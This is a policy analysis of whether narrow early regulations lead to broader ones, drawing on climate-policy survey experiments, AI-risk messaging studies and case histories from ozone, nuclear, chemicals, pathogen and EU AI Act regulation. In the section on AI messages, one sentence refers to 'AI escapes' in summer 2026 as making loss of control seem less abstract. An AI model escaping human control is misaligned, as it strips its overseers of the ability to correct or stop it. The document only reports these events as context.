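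Reminders of past behaviour can also have two effects that cancel out. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three American surveys of almost 6,000 people in total. Reminding people of what they had done for the climate made them feel more strongly that they had done enough, but also that they were someone who cares about the environment. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that recalling past actions could lower support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people considered how those actions fitted their values.

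A small measure can even make a more demanding one more popular by making it look fair. Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 2,600 people in France were asked about cutting the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h. The cut had 49% support on its own, 75% when paired with ministers restricting their own travel, and 74% when paired with a ban on private jets for the wealthy. Neither addition would do much for the climate. But people judged the measures as a package, so nobody could take the small one as a reason to skip the large one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for putting both in one bill than for passing the small one first.

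The best survey evidence for passing popular measures first comes from Switzerland. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,511 voters around the time of a June 2021 referendum on a stricter climate law. Each voter rated eight packages of climate policies on a five-point scale. The packages included randomly chosen taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights. Voters also said whether they had been personally influenced by existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour, such as payments for renewable energy and, in some cantons, tax reductions for electric cars.

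Support for the packages was 0.24 points higher among voters who reported much more influence (a difference of two standard deviations). The pattern was clearest for petrol. Among voters who reported no influence, average support fell from 3.04 with no petrol tax to 2.66 with the highest one. Among those who reported some influence, it fell only slightly, from 3.16 to 3.09. Petrol taxes also reduced support less in places with many charging stations for electric cars, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because support there started lower. At the highest tax it was 2.89, almost the same as the 2.86 in places with no stations.

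Montfort and colleagues call their evidence correlative because they randomised the taxes but not people's experience of earlier policies. Voters who like climate policy may simply be more willing to say that it influenced them. Montfort and colleagues point out, however, that the link was stronger among right-leaning voters, who usually like climate policy less. This weakens the objection somewhat, but right-leaning voters who credit a subsidy with changing their behaviour may be unusual in other ways too.

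In the actual referendum, 51.6% of voters rejected the law. Years of benefits had not yet made higher carbon prices acceptable to a majority. The government went back to subsidies, and 59.1% of voters approved a new climate law based on them in 2023.

These studies are easier to reconcile if support for a second step depends on what people conclude from the first. If they think the first step has mostly solved the problem, they see less need for a painful second one. This could be part of why concern about nuclear war fell after 1963 and interest in the ozone layer waned around the time of the 1978 spray-can ban. If the first step instead makes the second cheaper, fairer or more consistent with how people see themselves, support can hold steady or grow. Narrow AI rules have a disadvantage here because their benefits are harder to notice. Hardly anyone will know that they got a job interview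 because of an audit of hiring software, whereas a driver knows who paid for the discount on an electric car.

### Warnings and messages about AI

The main experiments on AI test almost the opposite effect, which is whether talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms such as discrimination, as some critics say. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout.

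This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, and it fits Tokson and colleagues' view that people can care about both kinds of risk. But the stepping-stone strategy goes in the opposite direction, from present harms to extreme ones, and the result may not hold there. The experiments also measured how worried people were after reading headlines, not how they reacted to learning that the government had already passed a law against one of the harms. In a closer test, researchers would tell some people that a law on hiring software had just passed, then ask everyone whether they supported licences for the most powerful models.

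*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

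The team works on advocacy and wants to use everyday concerns to build public demand for rules that reduce AI's risks more generally. It wrote the messages and has a stake in that strategy, though this does not make the results wrong. Each theme had only three messages, so wording can matter a lot. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The survey also only compared the messages with one another, so the one in last place might still persuade many people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people don't reject every warning of mass death. The survey took place before the AI escapes of summer 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

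Even if jobs and children are the best subjects for recruiting supporters, the test does not show what those supporters will do later. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may later back limits on advanced models, or may do nothing more once chatbots have to remind children to take a break. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

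### Legislators and lobbies

Of the participants in these studies, the policy school graduates in the 2019 experiments most closely resemble officials. More than half had held jobs that involved public policy, and the nudge reduced support for the tax among them too, so expertise does not necessarily prevent the effect. But their choices were hypothetical, and they could support both policies without giving anything up. A real legislature has limited time, so a small bill can displace a large one even if every member supports both. Surveys may therefore understate crowding out. They may also overstate it, because legislators have staff and campaigners to tell them what a small bill leaves out, and in the experiments that information restored support for the tax.

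Public opinion may also have little influence on AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, and that interest groups and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public ranks low. A fall of ten or fifteen points in support for a tax could decide a Swiss referendum, but a similar fall in support for AI licensing might not change any votes in Congress if few people choose candidates based on that issue.

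Public opinion surveys are even weaker evidence about how companies will act. Much of the theory of policy sequencing depends on early policies creating businesses that lobby for later ones, and a ten-minute questionnaire cannot test this. Companies can also use small measures to avoid large ones. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue that corporate opponents of systemic change benefit when attention goes to individual behaviour, as with campaigns about personal carbon footprints. An AI company might back a modest disclosure law to draw attention away from larger measures, or because it wants its competitors to bear the same costs. Its motives would depend on its products and rivals, as DuPont's did in 1986.

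## What separated the regimes that expanded from those that stalled

The case histories cover eight regimes, counting American chemicals law and the Stockholm Convention separately and using the EU's AI Act to represent artificial intelligence. The lags below run from the first rule to the year governments adopted the main expansion.

| Regime | First rule | Larger danger known? | Trigger | Years to main expansion | Outcome | What stayed outside |
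|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1978 American ban on most CFC sprays | Yes, since 1974 | Ozone hole, 1985 | 9 (1987) | Strengthened, then widened in 2016 | Nitrous oxide, feedstocks |
| Nuclear tests | 1963 ban on all but underground tests | Yes, nuclear war | End of the Cold War | 33 (1996) | Stalled, then widened on paper | Countries that have not ratified |
| Nuclear materials | 1971 model for safeguards on whole countries | Yes, since 1945 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | 26 (1997) | Strengthened | Military stocks |
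| American chemicals law | 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act | Partly | No single event | 40 (2016) | Stalled, then strengthened | In practice, most older chemicals |
| Stockholm Convention | 2001 treaty on 12 pollutants | Yes, other pollutants | None | 8 (2009) | Strengthened | Pollutants that don't fit its criteria |
| Genetic engineering | 1976 NIH guidelines | Yes, weapons | Bird flu experiments, 2011 | 36 (2012) | Retreated, then widened | Laboratories with no federal money |
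| Dangerous pathogens | 1996 rules on transfers | Yes, terrorism | Anthrax letters, 2001 | 6 (2002) | Strengthened, widened slightly | Unlisted organisms |
| EU AI Act | 2021 draft on uses of AI | Yes, to campaigners | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 (2024) | Widened before it passed | Research and testing |

In all eight cases, people knew something about the larger danger when the first rule was written, so ignorance can't explain why some regimes expanded quickly and others stalled.

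### How long expansion took

Five of the regimes, those for ozone, nuclear tests, nuclear materials, American chemicals law and dangerous pathogens, have a fairly clear first law and a clear later one. The lags between the two were 9, 33, 26, 40 and 6 years respectively, with a median of 26 and an average of about 23. Adding the other three regimes lowers the median to 17.5. These figures are uncertain because each lag depends on which two events one chooses.

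Ozone is the best example. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, start with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and consider the main elements complete five years later, in 1990, when the parties created the fund for developing countries and a procedure for dealing with violations. Counting from the spray-can ban in 1978 to the adoption of the Kigali Amendment in 2016 gives 38 years, or 41 if the count runs until the amendment took effect in 2019.

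Whether the nuclear test regime expanded depends on whether one counts a treaty at signature or at entry into force. Governments adopted the full test ban 33 years after the partial one, but it is still not in force 63 years after the partial ban. The rules on guarding nuclear material inside countries were adopted 25 years after the original convention and took effect 36 years after it.

Most of the five lags are also the wrong measure for the stepping-stone strategy. Only the nuclear-test lag ends in a clear widening, while the others mostly end in stricter rules against the same harm. If one counts only extensions to a different danger of national or global scale, the lags are 38 years for ozone (1978 to 2016), 33 for nuclear tests and 36 for genetic engineering. These figures are so close partly by luck, since measuring ozone from the Montreal Protocol to Kigali would give only 29 years.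 But on any reasonable choice of dates, each of these regimes took about a generation to widen this far. The EU took only three years because its legislators were still writing the first law.

### Mandates, reviews and amendments

With eight cases and at least seven plausible explanations, it would be easy to find some combination of explanations that fits every case. The cases that don't fit an explanation are therefore more informative than the ones that do.

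A broad founding mandate helped in two cases. A few general phrases in the Vienna Convention allowed the ozone treaty's members to regulate HFCs, and the wording of the 1971 safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA's Board to order checks for undeclared material without a new treaty. But a broad mandate saves a negotiation only when governments are already willing to act. The American chemicals law had a very broad mandate and still stalled for forty years.

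Scheduled scientific review has a similarly mixed record. The ozone panels regularly gave governments reasons to tighten the rules. The NIH's advisory committee also reviewed new evidence and for several years sensibly loosened the rules on recombinant DNA in response, but its reviews did little to prepare the government for deliberate misuse.

The 1992 climate convention also scheduled reviews of whether its commitments were adequate. At the first review, in 1995, governments decided to negotiate the binding targets that became the Kyoto Protocol. Fifteen years later, Bodansky and Diringer thought the climate regime had stalled. They suggested that governments may have tried to make it legally binding too quickly, before they had learned to trust it. The review had worked as planned, but many of the most important countries weren't ready for serious commitments.

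Rules seem more likely to expand when they are easy to amend. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments bind members without a new ratification, and the Stockholm Convention has a standard procedure for adding chemicals. By contrast, the 1963 test ban gave each of its three original members a veto over amendments, and two of them opposed a full ban in 1991.

Genetic engineering rules are hard to class as either expanded or stalled. American officials could keep adding conditions to research grants, which made a law covering every laboratory seem less urgent.

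Formal powers may also matter less than members' willingness to stretch them. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, originally had no system for dealing with members that broke its rules. Its members set up a standing committee in 1979, and Bodansky and Diringer describe how this committee gradually gave itself the job of recommending trade suspensions against persistent offenders, although the treaty does not specifically provide for this.

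### Who gains and who pays

Downs (1998) argues in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that new technology and prices are more likely to change governments' positions than years of persuasion in meetings. One commission on marine pollution banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies developed water-based ones. Spy satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground.

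Downs also says that American companies responded quickly to evidence about CFCs by developing substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for the Montreal Protocol. But DuPont resumed its research on substitutes only when regulation looked likely. The substitutes that made the treaty acceptable were therefore partly a response to the prospect of a treaty. This complicates Downs's argument, because political pressure can affect prices as well as be affected by them.

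The presence of companies that would profit from expansion is neither sufficient nor necessary for a regime to expand. Major DNA suppliers have endorsed mandatory screening, which would make their competitors bear the same screening costs, but Congress still has not made it law. In 1997, the IAEA's Board approved much more intrusive inspections even though no industry stood to profit greatly from them.

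Compensating those who bear the costs of a rule seems to matter most when they can refuse to take part. Developing countries could have stayed out of the ozone treaty. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018) reports that the Multilateral Fund had by then contributed more than $3.8 billion to help them switch to other chemicals. American laboratories that held anthrax could not opt out, so in 2002 Congress could extend the select agent rules and leave the laboratories to pay.

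Payments can also create opponents of the next step. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence from Germany, where subsidies helped build a large renewable energy industry. The industry then became a significant force against replacing the subsidies with higher carbon prices, because the change would threaten its business model.

In American chemicals law, the pressure came from other governments. Pahle and colleagues note that a patchwork of local rules can hamper trade so much that a national government steps in, which is roughly what happened in 2016. They also describe a more durable version of this process under the Clean Air Act, which let California request permission to set stricter vehicle standards that other states could then adopt. This repeatedly led to tighter federal standards. The 2016 chemicals law instead restricted the states' freedom to act first.

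A first safety rule may also affect whether people can still see the danger that remains. The 1963 test ban fits this explanation very well, because it moved nuclear tests underground, which removed the fallout that had frightened people but left the arms race in place. After the spray-can ban, by contrast, scientists could still measure the ozone layer, and they eventually found the hole. But visibility doesn't explain American chemicals law, because the EPA failed for decades to ban asbestos even though everyone knew it killed people.

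### Should a treaty start weak and include everyone?

Some scholars of international law, whom Downs calls transformationalists, recommend starting a treaty with nearly every country and requiring very little of them. They expect members to come to trust one another and accept stricter duties as they meet and exchange information.

Bodansky and Diringer give several examples of regimes that grew slowly but succeeded. The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950, but by 1970 its court had issued only nine judgments, and many countries still did not accept the court's authority. By 2010 the court was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. The 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America started with monitoring and research because governments disagreed about how serious acid rain was. The results helped convince them, and they later agreed on limits for individual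 pollutants.

These are successes chosen to illustrate a pattern, though Bodansky and Diringer readily admit that regimes can also stall or go backwards. Downs and two colleagues tried to count the failures as well. They examined 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed, and estimated how "deep" each one was, meaning how much its members had changed their behaviour since signing. (Downs later published a longer treatment with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, in 2000.)

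Fourteen of the agreements started as transformationalists recommend, with wide membership, undemanding commitments, decisions that required near-unanimity and no real penalties. Seven started with fewer countries and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others over time. The median agreement among these seven was 53% deeper than the median among the fourteen, nearly a third of which appeared to have achieved nothing.

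The other seven grew despite their strict rules, with membership rising by an average of 308%. That figure may partly reflect small starting memberships, since an agreement that goes from two members to eight has grown by 300%. Still, it is evidence that some countries will join a demanding agreement they did not help to write.

Downs admits that the depth scale is crude. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the size of each agreement, but they could not account for everything. Governments may choose a weak treaty because the problem is hard and they disagree about it. A strict treaty might have achieved nothing in those cases either. Downs also accepts that starting small is sometimes useless. For example, a ban on missile defence research would do little good if only developing countries joined it.

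These results show the risk of weak rules more than of narrow ones. The 14 agreements addressed their problems directly from the start, yet several stalled, so the Montreal Protocol's growth may not be typical.

The ozone regime could support either side. The Vienna Convention required no cuts, as transformationalists would advise. The Montreal Protocol set fixed targets, restricted trade with outsiders, and took effect in 1989 with only 29 countries and the European Community. However, Gilligan (2004) notes in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that those members, though few, accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption.

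Gilligan also questions whether adding members must weaken an agreement. In Gilligan's model, countries can bargain over a separate pollution limit for each member, so admitting a reluctant country doesn't force the others to do less. Adding members can weaken an agreement when they must all have the same limit. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, vote on a single limit. The sixth country's preference wins because it is in the middle. If only the five cleanest take part, the third country's preference wins, and the limit is stricter.

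The Kigali Amendment gives most developing countries more time to make cuts than developed ones, and some hot countries even longer. Birmpili adds that Russia and four other former Soviet republics got easier first steps than other developed countries. These differences let the treaty cover almost every country without reducing the cuts to what the most reluctant member would accept.

Evidence from trade agreements, however, suggests that flexible commitments do not always prevent dilution as more countries join. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimates how much the world's main trade agreement, and later the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members. The effect was largest when there were fewest members, and eventually became statistically insignificant as membership grew. Late joiners may also have differed from the founders in other ways that contributed to the decline.

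### Sequencing and lock-in

Climate researchers have come closest to testing whether one policy prepares the way for another. The working paper *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found that countries adopted carbon pricing late, after other climate policies. But it studied countries that eventually introduced a national carbon price, so it can show what usually came first, but not how many countries took the same first steps and then stopped. Anyone arguing that early policies are stepping stones to later ones needs that second number.

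Starting with an easy policy may not shrink the harder one needed later. The University of Toronto School of the Environment's *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026) summarises a study by Jessica Green and colleagues that used a model of the American economy to compare starting with subsidies for clean technology and starting with penalties for pollution. Starting with subsidies still required penalties of about the same size later to reach the same long-term cuts.

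The study is evidence against the hope that a series of pleasant measures will make the unpleasant one unnecessary, but it does not refute the political argument for sequencing. Jonas Meckling, who also worked on Pahle and colleagues' paper, has argued with others that support for green industries builds "winning coalitions" for carbon prices. If so, governments will find a penalty of the same size easier to pass.

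Sometimes the useful first step is to change who decides. Germany's economics ministry could obstruct plans for renewable energy until 2002, when the environment minister got responsibility for renewables transferred to the environment ministry. The transfer also helped the environment ministry build expertise. Pahle and colleagues treat it as part of the sequence that led to stronger policy. American chemicals law had no such change in the 1980s, when the White House budget office spent years disputing whether the EPA should handle asbestos.

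Exempting whatever already exists is a common cause of lock-in. Pahle and colleagues give the example of air pollution rules that are strict for new plants and lenient for old ones. Such exemptions make a law easier to pass, because current owners have less reason to fight it, but are hard to remove later. The Toxic Substances Control Act was similarly lenient toward chemicals already on the market.

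The political scientist Paul Pierson sees learning as the main way to get off a bad path, and Pahle and colleagues add that learning depends on monitoring. The nuclear inspectors monitored only declared material, so their annual results gave them little reason to doubt their methods until 1991.

Institutions can also change without anyone repealing the old rules. Kathleen Thelen, James Mahoney and other political scientists have named several ways this happens. Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones, as the EU did when it put a chapter on general-purpose models into a law about products. Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose or in a new way. The IAEA's Board came close to this in the early 1990s, when it used twenty-year-old agreements to justify looking for undeclared material. Drift means that a rule stays the same while circumstances change, so it gradually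 covers less of the problem. The NIH guidelines drifted as the greatest concern moved from accidents with engineered bacteria to the deliberate enhancement of viruses.

Most of the expansions in the table involved layering. This was politically convenient because nobody had to reopen the original bargain, but it also left many early gaps in place, such as the AI Act's exemption for research and testing.

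### Do shocks do most of the work?

Shocks may matter much more than mandates, amendment rules and coalitions. On this view, a disaster or discovery causes the expansion, and the earlier rules affect only the form of the new ones. The timing of the expansions gives this view a lot of support.

Four of the five regimes used to calculate the first median had an obvious trigger, and their lags total 74 years. About four-fifths of that time, 60 years, passed before the triggers: seven years for ozone, 28 for nuclear tests (if its trigger, the end of the Cold War, is dated to 1991), 20 for nuclear materials and five for pathogens. Governments then took between one and six years to act. If this is how regimes expand, it might be better to prepare a good bill for the next disaster than to spend years passing a narrow one now.

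People can easily pick a trigger in hindsight and forget the shocks that changed little. Neither the synthetic poliovirus of 2002 nor the smallpox DNA that a reporter bought in 2006 led Congress to require screening of DNA orders. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, exporting countries agreed on common rules for nuclear sales, and new IAEA agreements on single facilities ruled out explosives of any kind. But IAEA inspectors still did not look for secret programmes.

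Kigali is a bigger problem for this explanation because it is the clearest widening of any treaty in the table, and no sudden event set it off. Birmpili, who led the Ozone Secretariat, describes six years of discussions followed by a year of formal negotiations. The parties made a long list of objections, grouped them, and tried to resolve the technical ones before arguing about the wording. They also held informal workshops where delegates could explore ideas without defending their government's position. A week before the final agreement, 19 philanthropic organisations promised $53 million for energy efficiency projects.

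Birmpili, an official who organised the talks, may give diplomacy too much credit, but no obvious shock explains the amendment instead. She also acknowledges that the amendment stayed within the industries the treaty already covered, and leaves open whether the same structure could work elsewhere. The Stockholm Convention's list has also grown without a disaster, and the additions have mostly resembled the chemicals already on it. Regimes seem able to expand in this limited way through routine work.

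Earlier rules can also turn an event into a shock. Iraq's weapons programme embarrassed the IAEA so badly because Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Without that commitment, the discovery would have been alarming but would not have discredited the inspection system. By contrast, British scientists in Antarctica found the ozone hole without any help from the ozone treaty.

Having an earlier rule does not necessarily make lawmakers respond much faster. Congress had no regime to build on when it passed the first law on dangerous pathogens, about a year after Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria. By the time of the anthrax letters, there was a list of pathogens and an office to run it, but the main law that followed still took about eight months.

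The earlier rule had a much greater effect on who was covered. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended a law that already applied to private laboratories, so the stricter rules covered those laboratories too, but only if they held a listed agent. When bird flu experiments caused another alarm in the United States ten years later, officials built on grant conditions instead. Their rules now apply to unlisted organisms but still leave out laboratories with no federal money.
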